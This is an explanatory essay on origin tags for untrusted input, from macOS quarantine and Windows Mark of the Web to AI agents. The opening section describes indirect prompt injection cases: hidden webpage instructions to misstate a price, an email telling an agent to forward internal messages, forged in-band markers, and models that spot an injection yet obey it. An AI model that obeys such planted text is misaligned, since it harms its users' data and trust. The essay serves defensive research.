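# Origin tags on untrusted input: from macOS file quarantine to AI agents

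## Prompt injection and the idea of tagging where text came from

An origin tag is metadata that records where data came from, regardless of what the data contains. Operating systems have put such tags on downloaded files for about two decades. macOS, for instance, attaches a quarantine attribute to a file that arrives from the internet and checks it before the file first runs as a program. AI agents also take in data from strangers, in the form of web pages, emails and documents, and a stranger can plant text in these that an agent then obeys as though its user had typed it. Tagging that text with its origin is an obvious thing to try, but how much it could help depends on how agents process what they read.

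### How an agent reads a page

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The system has a language model at its centre, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, does those things for it.

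The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness first assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and the model continues it. If the continuation is a tool call (a short structured passage that names a tool and its inputs), the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and hands the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call. The context window is the text the model can take in at one time, and it contains everything the model has to work from at a given step.

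Suppose a user asks what the council charges for bin collection. The model produces a call to fetch the council's page, and the harness fetches it and places it after the question in the same context window. The model receives both as tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web programmers, describes models as treating all text, instructions and user data as "a single sequence of tokens". Harnesses place special markers between the parts, and developers train models to give a user's words more weight than a fetched page's. But the markers are tokens too, and models are only trained to follow them, with no code to enforce it.

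Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this case. He published a fake council page with a subscription price of £52 and hid six instructions in it for AI assistants, including one to say that the subscription was free. Text extractors, which turn a web page into plain text for a model, keep the words but ignore the styling, so white text on a white background looks the same as the rest of the page's text. Two of the instructions, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description, never reached a model. The other four did, mixed in with the collection days. The model therefore received the £52 price that a human visitor saw and, a few lines later, the hidden request to call the subscription free.

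This is indirect prompt injection: instructions planted in content that an agent reads, which the model follows as if its user had given them. (In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text.) A wrong bin price does little damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a worse case, in which a user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

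*AI Injection Attacks*, a post on text/plain by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, compares prompt injection to the oldest class of memory bugs. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker who overflows a data buffer can get the machine to run the overflow as code. Processor makers eventually added a small system of tags and checks that marks regions of memory as data and refuses to execute them. A standard language model has no comparable protection. Instructions and data reach it as tokens in the same channel, and it follows an instruction through the same computation it uses to read a price. The specialist says he does not know whether a model that cleanly separates the two is possible.

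### How common it is, and how often it works

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then validated the matches with a partly manual procedure. They confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The true figure is higher, because a phrase list misses disguised wording and most languages other than English. Google also scanned the archive and found that injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most of the injections it found looked like pranks and experiments.

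Models mostly ignore such text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the injected pages, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs. Attacks that people have refined succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes older and smaller models, reports an average success rate of 19.6%.

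These numbers are much lower for the best current models. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from the strongest competition attacks, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, the 15-attempt figure was 4.1%. The strongest model from any other developer had an overall 15-attempt rate of 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Training therefore helps a great deal, but much more for some models than others. It can't guarantee that an attack will fail, and an attacker can easily retry by sending another email, which is the reason to look for protection outside the model.

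### Tag, propagate, gate

In the file-quarantine pattern, software marks data with its origin when the data arrives. Anything later made from that data also carries the mark. Before a risky action, a check reads the mark and allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

When the data is text and a language model processes it, it is no longer clear who sets the tag, what happens to the tag when something rewrites the content, or what the gate checks and when.

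It makes sense for the harness to set the tag, because it ran the tool and has a record of the address it fetched. But the address alone is too coarse a label, since a single page may hold an article by its publisher, comments by visitors, advertisements and text from other websites. text/plain points out that this mix makes any list of "known good" sites unreliable. Khodayari and colleagues traced about a fifth of the injections they found to material that outsiders had supplied to a hosting platform, such as job postings. A tag that records only the web address would attribute all of that material to the platform. The website could label the text instead, since it can distinguish its own text from its visitors'. Chrome's draft interface for agents has a field for this purpose, which honest sites have good reason to fill in but hostile sites do not.

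Text differs most from files when it is rewritten. A copied file is identical to the original, but an agent seldom copies text exactly. It extracts, condenses, translates, writes notes into a memory store and briefs other agents, and each time it produces new text with no link to the old page unless the harness records one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected instructions can persist in an agent's memory and resurface in later decisions, long after the original source has gone. Information-flow theory has a strict rule for combining the labels of several inputs, but someone still has to apply it at every rewrite.

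The first rewriting happens before the model sees anything, and Khodayari and colleagues measured its effect. They showed their models the same pages in four forms. Compliance was 3.9% when the harness-side software had flattened the page to plain text, 1.1% for the page's full HTML, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% for the raw server response. The HTML and raw figures make the models look better than they are, because a fifth to a quarter of those runs failed when the input was too long for some context windows. The snapshot is a fairer comparison, with a failure rate of 3.5%. Flattening removed the clues that a passage was hidden, and compliance was more than three times as high as with the snapshot. Those clues were not origin tags, but software that discards them will discard a tag written into the page just as easily.

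The gate can check a downloaded program when it is first run. Text has no such moment, because it has already entered a model's computation once the model has read it. The check has to move to the next point where the agent can affect the world, which is the tool call. Not every call needs a check, since looking up the weather is harmless while sending an email may not be. Chrome for Developers asks sites to flag tools with significant effects, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the browser can ask the user first. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also cites the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is most vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An origin tag would let a harness detect that untrusted content has come in, and from then on restrict access to private data and external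 communication. This would not help with Saxton's bin price, where the damage is a false sentence in the answer and no tool call follows for the gate to stop.

### Origin is not malice

An origin tag on a web page covers the whole page. It does not identify the injected sentence or indicate whether the author meant harm. Most security products that deal with prompt injection do try to make such judgements. Anthropic, for example, runs detectors over tool results to flag passages that resemble injected instructions.

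Judging whether text is an injection is hard partly because much of the text that addresses machines is innocent. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned 217 million web responses for the security company Signals Corps and found 7,959 sites whose headers (the technical preamble that a browser never displays) contained text for AI agents. Thirty of those sites were attempting an injection. Google's scanners found so many security articles quoting well-known attack phrases that the company needed pattern matching, then a language model, then human reviewers to filter them out. Google also found site owners using hidden instructions to add useful context to AI summaries.

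The motives behind confirmed injections vary. Khodayari and colleagues counted roughly 4,100 that try to protect personal data or copyright and 3,100 that try to expose bots, typically by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. A forum's owner and the person whose agent is filling in the form may disagree about whether the bot trap is an attack.

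An origin tag avoids that argument, since where a page came from is a matter of record, but it marks everything on the page the same way. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. The document contained nothing malicious for a detector to find. A tag would have covered all six problems equally. It could support a rule about the document as a whole, such as one that forbids anything in it from causing an email to be sent. Since most of what a working agent reads comes from somewhere else, such a rule will apply most of the time, to harmless pages as well as malicious ones.

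### Marks inside the text and labels outside it

The last distinction is where the mark is placed. An in-band mark is part of the same text as the content it describes. For example, a harness might add a line before and after each fetched page to mark the text between them as untrusted, or alter the page's characters so that the model can see its origin throughout. An out-of-band label is stored in a separate field that the content cannot change. The macOS attribute is out-of-band because it is stored separately from the file's contents. Chrome's field for untrusted content is also out-of-band because it is part of the tool's description, which a visitor's comment returned by the tool cannot change.

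An in-band mark, one written into the text itself, can be forged. If a plain line of text marks the end of the untrusted part, an attacker can put the same line in a web page and follow it with text meant to pass as the user's. Also, only the model can act on an in-band mark, and it does so with the same trained habits that injections exploit. Ordinary code can act on a label in a separate field. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of CaMeL, a design in which an interpreter outside the model tracks where each piece of data originated and applies the security policy at the moment of execution.

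A label can be hard to forge and still not be enforced. Many model interfaces have a typed role for each message, so a tool result arrives in a different field from a user's request, and nothing written inside the result can change which field it is in. The software then joins all the messages into one sequence for the model, with markers between them. The label resists forgery up to that point, but afterwards its effect depends on the model again, unless the harness keeps its own copy of the label and checks it at the tool call. Even a model that recognises an injection may follow it. In six of their runs, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model explicitly identify the planted instruction and carry it out anyway, for example by switching to German.

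## How macOS sets, spreads and checks the quarantine attribute

The macOS quarantine attribute, com.apple.quarantine, is an extended attribute, a small named record that the file system stores alongside a file. Apple introduced it with Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007, several years before Gatekeeper. Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that now checks a marked program before its first run. Apple documents the settings a developer needs and the warnings a user will see, but little of what happens in between. Outsiders have worked out much of that by reading system logs and reverse-engineering Apple's software. Howard Oakley, a Mac developer, has published many such findings on his blog, The Eclectic Light Company. His article *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* covers the attribute's history and format.

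### Who attaches the attribute

A downloaded file gets the attribute only if the program that saved it takes part in the scheme. Most apps do so through a key called LSFileQuarantineEnabled in Info.plist, the settings file that every Mac app contains. Apple's reference page *LSFileQuarantineEnabled* defines the key as a true-or-false value for whether the files an app creates are quarantined by default. Safari sets it to true, so macOS attaches the attribute to each file the browser creates, and Safari's own code doesn't have to.

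Apple keeps a list of overrides for some apps that leave the key out or set it to false. The Eclectic Light Company's *Who decides to quarantine files?* traces the list to Exceptions.plist, a file inside a system component called the CoreTypes bundle. For example, the entry for Transmission, a popular BitTorrent client, turns on quarantine for everything the program saves. The list covers several other BitTorrent programs, but not all. Users cannot change the key or the list, because editing Info.plist breaks the app's signature and macOS protects the CoreTypes bundle from modification.

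Some software attaches the attribute explicitly. AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files between nearby devices, marks the apps it delivers, even when both Macs belong to the same person.

In all other cases, macOS sets no quarantine attribute by default. It does not monitor the network connection and mark whatever arrives. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, notes on the company's developer forum that most Unix-style tools, including the common command-line downloader curl, don't mark their downloads. Oakley calls the arrangement "very much a gentleman's agreement".

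The App Sandbox, which every App Store app runs in, is stricter. It confines an app to its own files unless the user grants more access. In the forum thread *How to remove quarantine flags for files downloaded by sandboxed app*, a developer wanted an App Store app to download code libraries without the attribute. Setting LSFileQuarantineEnabled to false made no difference. A command to delete the attribute failed for lack of permission, and a call to Apple's programming interface reported success but left the attribute in place. Only an entitlement, a permission that the developer adds to the app, stopped the tagging. Quinn replied that Apple meant that entitlement for apps that generate code on the user's own machine, such as programming environments, not for running code from the internet.

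Oakley's article on the rules says that new files from sandboxed apps should also lack the attribute by default. That seems to conflict with this case and with a second thread, *macOS 14.5 marks files opened in non-notarized apps with quarantine attribute*, in which Quinn confirms that the sandbox normally tags files. The tagging is meant to stop a sandboxed app from writing a script and getting it to run outside the sandbox.

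### What the attribute contains

A typical attribute is a line of text with four fields, which semicolons separate:

0083;5991b778;Safari.app;BC4DFC58-0D26-460D-9688-81D119298642

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0083 | Status flags, as a hexadecimal number |
| 5991b778 | The time when the attribute was attached, in hexadecimal |
| Safari.app | The program responsible, normally the one that downloaded the file |
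| BC4DFC58-… | A unique identifier (UUID) that points to a database entry |

The time is in the Unix format, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. In decimal, 5991b778 is 1,502,721,912, or 14:45:12 UTC on 14 August 2017.

macOS stores the web address in the QuarantineEvents database, a file in the user's Library folder, rather than in the line itself. The UUID is the key for looking it up. An entry can hold the file's original location, the address that supplied the data and the way it arrived, with separate categories for web downloads, email attachments, instant messages and calendar attachments. Each user has a separate database, so the UUID on a file is no help to other users of the same Mac. Oakley could not establish whether macOS ever deletes old entries.

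The attribute on its own therefore records only that Safari saved something at a certain time, and the rest of the file's origin is in a second record stored elsewhere. Quinn also advises developers whose code quarantines files or removes them from quarantine to use Apple's API rather than modify the attribute directly, since Apple does not treat the attribute itself as a supported interface. Apple has changed how it uses the status flags between versions of macOS.

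### How the attribute spreads

The quarantine attribute is stored separately from a file's contents, so a program that copies the file has to copy both to preserve the quarantine. The Finder, the Mac's file manager, does this, and a duplicate of a quarantined download is also quarantined. A program that only reads the contents and writes them into a new file doesn't copy the attribute, and the new file gets its own only if the rules for that program require it.

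In an example from the second forum thread, a developer's sandboxed image viewer wrote a log to a temporary file and then copied the text into another file in a permanent folder. Both files ended up with the attribute, although neither had come from the internet. The sandbox tags any file the app writes, so it would have tagged the second file whatever its contents, even though the tag appears to have followed the copied text.

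A browser attaches the quarantine attribute to a Zip file it downloads, but unpacking that file creates new files. Archive Utility, the unpacking program that comes with macOS, attaches the attribute to every item it extracts. macOS has no general rule that unpacked files must inherit the attribute from their archive, and some other unpacking tools do not pass it on.

The unpacker passes on the archive's quarantine attribute to the files it extracts, so files from an archive without the attribute are unmarked. Oakley's *Use Providable to check file histories* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2025) explains how to get one of his own apps onto a Mac unmarked by deleting the attribute from the Zip file before unpacking it. Files from an archive downloaded with curl are also unmarked, because the archive doesn't have the attribute.

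### The check at first launch

Gatekeeper checks apps, plug-ins and installers from outside the App Store when a user opens them. It verifies that the software comes from an identified developer, is notarised by Apple and has not been altered, according to *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, a chapter of Apple's security guide. It then asks for the user's approval, in case someone has disguised a program as an ordinary document.

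The identity check and the alteration check both rely on a digital signature. A developer signs an app with a certificate that Apple issued, and any later change to the code makes the signature invalid. Notarisation is a separate step. The developer sends the finished app to Apple before releasing it, and Apple scans it for malware. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket that a Mac can look up. Apple can revoke the ticket later if the app turns out to be malware. Passing this scan for known malware is a weaker assurance than a human review of what the app does.

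Oakley recorded a first launch on macOS 26.6.1 for The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn’t been notarised?* (2026). His test app had an ad hoc signature, which protects the code against changes but identifies no developer. By default macOS would have refused to open it, so he first changed a security setting to allow apps from anywhere. The log shows the following order of events:

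| Seconds after the double-click | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | macOS checks the signature |
| 0.06 | Gatekeeper starts its assessment |
| 0.07 | macOS notes the quarantine attribute and classes the app as an unsafe executable |
| 0.07 | macOS starts looking for a notarisation ticket online |
| 0.27 | XProtect, Apple's malware scanner, starts its scan |
| 0.41 | The scan ends and the approval dialog appears |
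| 1.81 | The user approves |
| 1.86 | macOS updates the quarantine attribute |
| 1.87 | macOS creates the app's process |

The sequence took under two seconds, and macOS spent most of that time waiting for the user to click. macOS created the app's process only in the last step, so none of the app's code ran before the checks finished and the user agreed.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Do apps launch faster in macOS Tahoe?* (2025) reports that macOS 26 no longer runs the XProtect scan on notarised apps, presumably because Apple has already scanned the same code. Skipping the scan did little to speed up launches. Calibre, an e-book manager of about a gigabyte, still took 10.4 seconds to reach the approval dialog, while macOS wrote about 13,000 log entries on verifying signatures.

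Oakley's 2026 tests also show which checks depend on the attribute. He tried three doctored apps, each with and without the attribute. The app with a broken signature and the app with no signature failed to open either way. Under default settings, macOS proposed moving the quarantined copy of the third app, which had an ad hoc signature, to the Trash, but it opened the unmarked copy with no warning.

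Gatekeeper still looks for a notarisation ticket when an app has no quarantine attribute, but it lets the app run whatever the result, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* (2024) explains. A missing ticket therefore stops only apps that have the attribute. It is less clear whether macOS scans apps without the attribute for malware. Apple's guide says that macOS checks all software for known malware when it is first opened, however it arrived, whereas The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Tahoe quicker to launch apps first time?* (2025) says that apps outside quarantine normally skip the additional checks.

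As a further precaution, macOS runs some apps from a random, read-only location. According to Apple's guide, this keeps a harmless app from automatically loading a malicious plug-in packaged alongside it. macOS relocates an app if it has the quarantine attribute, the user opens it through the Finder or a similar route, and the user has not yet moved it out of the folder where it arrived. The relocation ends when the user drags the app by itself to another folder. It continues if the user drags several apps together, even to the Applications folder, so some apps keep running from a random location long after the user thinks they are installed.

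### Approval and override

When an app passes its first check, macOS records the approval by changing the status field from 0083 to 00C3. This switches on a single bit, taking the last eight binary digits from 10000011 to 11000011. macOS keeps the rest of the attribute, including the time, program name and UUID, so approval doesn't erase the record of where the app came from.

Later launches are much quicker. Calibre took about 0.65 seconds on its second and third runs. macOS reused its earlier evaluation, according to the log, and made no new request for a notarisation ticket.

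Users can still run an app that fails the notarisation check, but Apple has made this harder. Before macOS Sequoia, a user could Control-click the app, choose Open and confirm. Apple confirmed in August 2024 that Sequoia would remove this option (MacRumors, *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security*, 2024). The user now has to try to open the app, go to Privacy & Security in System Settings, click Open Anyway and confirm again (Apple, *Safely open apps on your Mac*). macOS then saves the app as an exception and opens it normally after that. The stricter procedure applies only to apps that carry the quarantine attribute.

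The change annoyed many experienced users, and *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual Menu Override* (Tsai, 2024) collects their complaints. The journalist Jason Snell counted nearly half a dozen steps in the new procedure. The argument for the change is that criminals had begun to package malware with instructions to right-click and choose Open, which bypassed the warning. Tsai doubts that a harder override helps someone who already believes a fake app is genuine. The longer procedure gives users more time to reconsider but no new information about the program, and criminals can rewrite their instructions to match.

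### Documents carry the attribute too

Most files with a quarantine attribute are not programs. Oakley found the attribute on 48% of the 57,884 documents in a folder on his own Mac (*Last Week on My Mac*, The Eclectic Light Company, 2025). Browsers mark downloaded PDFs the same way they mark downloaded apps, and Archive Utility marks every document it unpacks.

Opening such a document does not trigger a Gatekeeper check, and macOS never updates the flag to show that someone has opened it. In the Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine: Documents*, Oakley looked for signs that another part of macOS uses the attribute to detect malicious documents, and found none. The logs looked the same whether or not a document had the attribute, and XProtect's data files did not appear to contain definitions for malicious document types.

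Many documents with a quarantine attribute have never been on the internet. The Eclectic Light Company's *Explainer: Quarantine* gives the example of a screenshot, which gains the attribute when it is opened in Preview and saved. The App Sandbox, in which Preview runs, adds it. This kind of attribute has no UUID because there was no download to enter in the quarantine database, and the missing UUID is one way to distinguish it from an attribute set on a download. Howard Oakley, who writes the site, suggests that it might now be more efficient to mark the files that are not quarantined.

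macOS treats documents that can contain code differently from other documents. Quinn quarantined two files, test.txt and test.md, in the same way. The plain text file always opened, but macOS blocked the Markdown file. Quinn explained that Markdown, a simple format for styled text, can include HTML, which counts as code for quarantine purposes, though he was not certain of all the rules. macOS also normally refuses to run a shell script that has the quarantine attribute.

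The current release, macOS 27, extends this treatment to the property lists used by launchd, the system program that starts background software. These small files name a program and specify when to run it. launchd no longer loads a property list that has the quarantine attribute. *macOS 27 Golden Gate* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security researcher Patrick Wardle on the change. A property list contains only settings, but loading it can start a program, so macOS applies the check at that point.

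These rules all require macOS to tell from a file's type whether the file could cause something to run. This test would not work for an AI agent, because a language model can take instructions from plain text.

### A second tag for the app that wrote a file

In macOS Ventura, Apple added another extended attribute, com.apple.provenance. The security guide has only one sentence on it, which says that Gatekeeper tracks the provenance of files that downloaded software writes. Nakagawa (2025) worked out the mechanism by reverse engineering in *XUnprotect*, a study of Apple's malware removal tools.

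At the end of an app's first launch, after Gatekeeper has finished its checks, a system program called syspolicyd generates an 11-byte number for the app, eight bytes of which are random. It writes the number to the app as a com.apple.provenance attribute and adds a row to a system database with the app's location, its signature details and the time. macOS then attaches the same number to any file that the app creates, opens for writing, renames or alters in certain other ways. Programs that the app starts inherit the number and pass it on as well. An investigator who finds a suspicious file can use its number to look up the app responsible.

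The database can also link one program to another. Nakagawa assigned Google Chrome's number to a code library, as if Chrome had saved it to disk, and had a separate program load it. The library got its own row in the database, with a pointer to Chrome's row. An investigator can follow such pointers to trace malware that installs more malware in stages.

The two attributes differ most in who controls them. An app can opt out of writing the quarantine attribute, and anyone who can modify a file can strip it. The system writes the provenance attribute, and developers have no setting to change that. The Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine, MACL and provenance* adds that System Integrity Protection, which restricts changes to protected parts of macOS even for an administrator, normally prevents anyone from removing the provenance attribute directly. But the provenance attribute does not appear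 to block anything. macOS uses it to investigate past events, and uses the less protected quarantine attribute to decide what may run.

Provenance tracking also depends on quarantine. An app normally receives its number during the first-launch checks, so an app that arrives without a quarantine attribute skips the full checks and never receives one. Apple's own apps and those from the App Store have no numbers either. When one of them edits a file, macOS leaves any existing provenance attribute unchanged, so the file still points to the tracked app that wrote to it before. Updates cause another kind of error. Oakley found files belonging to one app, WhatRoute, with a number that his tool attributed to a different app, iStatistica Pro. The same updating software had updated both apps and left its own number on the files it replaced.

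Even a correct provenance number identifies only the app, not what the app was reading. Suppose a tracked app opens a downloaded report and saves a summary of it. The summary gets the app's provenance number and, if the app runs in the App Sandbox, a quarantine attribute with no UUID. Neither can be traced back to the website that published the report. An AI agent running as an ordinary Mac app would likewise leave its own number on every file it wrote, with no record of whose words it had used.

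## How file origin tags have fared in practice on macOS and Windows

The Windows counterpart of the quarantine attribute is the Mark of the Web. Windows and most browsers attach it to downloaded files, and programs such as Microsoft Office check it before running any code in a file. Attackers have long looked for gaps in both systems. Failures have occurred at all three steps: some files never receive a tag, some lose it, and sometimes the check goes wrong.

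The Mark of the Web is stored in an alternate data stream, a second set of data that Microsoft's NTFS file system keeps under the same file name. The stream contains a number for the zone the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists five zones: the computer itself (0), the local intranet (1), trusted sites (2), the internet (3) and restricted sites (4). By default, only files from the internet and restricted sites zones get the mark. Browsers usually write the web address into the stream too, whereas macOS keeps the address in a separate database.

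### Downloads that never get a tag

The command-line downloader curl doesn't attach the quarantine attribute, and malware has used this gap for years. *Gatekeeper Bypass*, by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, names CoinTicker, Shlayer and Bundlore as malware families that download their payloads with curl. Red Canary's *Gatekeeper Bypass* adds WindTail, oRAT and ChromeLoader, which used curl or wget, a similar tool.

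An attacker can only use curl on someone's Mac if malicious code is already running there or the user agrees to type a command. The gap is therefore most useful in the second stage of an attack, when a small program that got in some other way downloads the rest without a further check. An attacker could instead look for victims whose usual download app doesn't tag files, but Red Canary considers this harder because the attacker has to find out which app the victim uses and then persuade them to download something with it.

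Files can also arrive by routes that the tagging scheme doesn't cover. Files from USB drives, external disks and shared network drives don't get the quarantine attribute, according to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Windows has a similar gap with OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. According to Microsoft, a browser may mark a file that it downloads from OneDrive, but the program that syncs OneDrive folders to a computer doesn't mark the same file. If a stranger's spreadsheet gets into a shared folder, everyone who syncs that folder receives it without a mark. An agent that reads shared folders would need a label for who wrote each file, because the route a file took is a poor guide to who wrote it.

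### Tags lost in copying and unpacking

The Mark of the Web exists only on NTFS drives. A file copied to a USB stick with the older FAT32 format loses its mark, and copying the file back doesn't restore the mark.

Editing can also remove the mark. Stevens (2022), in *7-Zip Editing & MoW*, added a text file to a marked Zip archive with 7-Zip, a free archive program, and found that the mark was gone because 7-Zip had written a new archive and replaced the old one with it. Many editing programs save files this way. The replacement has the same name and folder, but the file system treats it as a new file, so the old file's mark doesn't carry over automatically.

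7-Zip was also slow to pass the mark on to extracted files, adding the feature only in version 22.00 in June 2022. According to Bitdefender, its developer had held back because of the overhead of adding an extra stream to each file. Stevens noted that the new feature was off by default. One setting passes the mark on only to Office files, which 7-Zip identifies by their extension.

Zero Day Initiative's *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in the feature that let files be extracted from a specially made archive without the mark. The researchers reported it in October 2024, and version 24.09 fixed it. According to the release note quoted in Openwall (2025), the flaw involved nested archives, where one archive contains another. Before the fix, attackers had used the flaw to deliver malware, according to an analysis by the security company Trend Micro reported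 in heise online's *7-Zip*.

Mac archive programs had the same problem. Unit 42 found five third-party programs (iZip, Archiver, BetterZip, WinRAR and 7z Utility) that extracted files from common archive formats without the quarantine attribute. VMware Fusion, which runs a second operating system inside a window, dropped the attribute when a user copied a file into a virtual Mac. Apple's own command-line unpacking tools don't pass the attribute on either.

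The developers of iZip, Archiver and BetterZip told Unit 42 that they had fixed the problem or were about to. BetterZip already quarantined extracted apps but still had to extend this to nested archives, which 7-Zip also missed. VMware replied that users who need high security can restrict their Macs to App Store software. Apple declined to act, telling the researchers that "It's up to the developer to implement quarantining".

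Apple's position makes every developer whose program writes a new file from an old one responsible for copying the origin tag, and most of these developers gain nothing visible from doing it. For tags to reach an AI agent, developers of the page extractors and summarisers it depends on would also have to copy them to their output.

### Flaws in the operating systems

Other failures came from Apple's and Microsoft's own code. In November 2022 Microsoft patched a flaw that let files from the internet go unmarked, which attackers were already exploiting. *CVE-2022-41091 Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* warns that the flaw weakened features that rely on the mark, such as Protected View, the restricted mode in which Office opens downloaded documents.

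The same month's updates made Windows pass the mark from a downloaded ISO file to the files inside it. Previously, only the ISO file itself had the mark. An ISO file is a copy of a disc's contents, and Windows opens it as if the user had inserted a DVD. Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes Windows zero-day bug exploited to push malware* (2022) reports that Bill Demirkapi, an engineer in Microsoft's security response centre, confirmed the fix.

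In July 2022, Microsoft researchers found a flaw that prevented macOS from attaching the quarantine attribute to a downloaded app. Apple then patched the flaw. Their report also lists six earlier flaws in Gatekeeper, sorted by cause. In three cases macOS failed to assign the attribute, and in the other three the software that enforces the check misjudged the file or did not read the attribute. The six flaws are only examples, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. But better tagging would not have prevented the enforcement failures, because the files were tagged and the check still let them through.

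Such flaws keep appearing. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* (2026) lists two from May 2026. One, which Apple describes as a "file quarantine bypass", let a malicious disk image bypass Gatekeeper, and the other let a ZIP archive do so. Apple's descriptions, a sentence or two each, are too short to show which step failed. In July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity institute reported another quarantine bypass using a ZIP archive, this time in older versions of macOS (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28900* (2026)). Archives and disk images recur in these reports on both systems because opening one produces files that need their own tags.

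### Tags on files that never left the Mac

A scheme can also tag too many files. In April 2019 Howard Oakley found that sandboxed Mac apps were attaching the quarantine attribute to local documents that they had only opened. If a user removed the attribute from a film, opened the film in QuickTime Player and closed it without playing it, the attribute was likely to come back. PDFs opened in Preview behaved the same way. The Eclectic Light Company's *Sandboxing makes quarantine flags almost meaningless* reports that more than 125,000 of the roughly 500,000 files in his Documents folder had the attribute. A large proportion of these attributes were too short to contain the identifier that a download gets.

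The behaviour mostly affected file types previously associated with security flaws, such as images, films and PDFs. If a file already had an attribute from a download, the app left that attribute unchanged. But the attribute alone no longer showed that a file had come from the internet, a result Oakley compared to the boy who cried wolf.

It is unclear whether the 2019 finding still holds in macOS 26. Under the default rule that The Eclectic Light Company gave for that version in December 2025, new files from sandboxed apps should have no attribute. This appears to contradict the finding, but the rule is about creating files, while the finding was about opening them, and Oakley did not repeat the earlier test. Oakley's 2025 count of 48% doesn't settle the question either, because it came from a different and much smaller folder and included real downloads.

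The extra tags did little harm to most documents, because macOS runs no check when a user opens one. But the developer Rich Siegel told Oakley that many users could no longer run scripts that had acquired the attribute. Removing it helped only until the next time a sandboxed app opened the file. A wrong tag does almost no harm until some check acts on it, so many wrong tags can accumulate before anyone has a reason to complain.

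### The Office macro block

The best evidence that a check on origin can work comes from Microsoft Office. Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and for years criminals emailed documents with malicious ones. The email security company Proofpoint counted more than 700 such campaigns in 2021 using VBA, the main macro language in Office, and almost as many using XL4, an older kind specific to Excel (cited in Vumetric's *No more macros?*, 2023).

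Office already checked for the mark at that time. When a user opened a marked document, Office showed a warning with an Enable Content button, and one click ran the macros. Attackers wrote their documents to persuade people to click the button. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in marked files by default. The new warning has no such button. To run the macros, a user has to close the document, open the file's Properties window and tick the Unblock box, which deletes the mark.

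Office makes several checks before it blocks a file's macros. It allows them if the file is in a folder that the user or an administrator has exempted, or if a trusted publisher has signed them. It then applies any policy the organisation has set. Finally, it allows the macros if the user had clicked Enable Content for that file before the change.

Microsoft started rolling out the block to preview users on 12 April 2022, withdrew it from the main release after customers complained, and resumed on 27 July, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reports. Organisations that take updates more slowly got it in October 2022 or January 2023. The block applies only to Office on Windows.

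Macro attacks fell sharply. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, which covers campaigns its researchers analysed by hand, reports that the use of macro attachments dropped by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA alone, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and about 21 in June. By early 2023 macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros*. IBM's threat research team, X-Force, counted emails instead of campaigns and found 93% fewer with VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022.

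The 66% fall that Proofpoint reported ended in June 2022, before the block had reached most organisations, so much of it must have come from attackers changing their methods after Microsoft announced the block. The figure also includes XL4 macros, which Microsoft restricted under a separate change announced in October 2021. A single criminal group can also shift the totals. XL4 campaigns jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active. But later figures from both companies show that macro use did not recover once the block was in place.

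### What attackers used instead

Many attackers switched to other kinds of attachment. Proofpoint measured these changes over the same nine months:

| Type of attachment | Change in campaigns, October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Office files with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts combined | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts (LNK files) | Up 1,675% |
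| HTML files | More than doubled |

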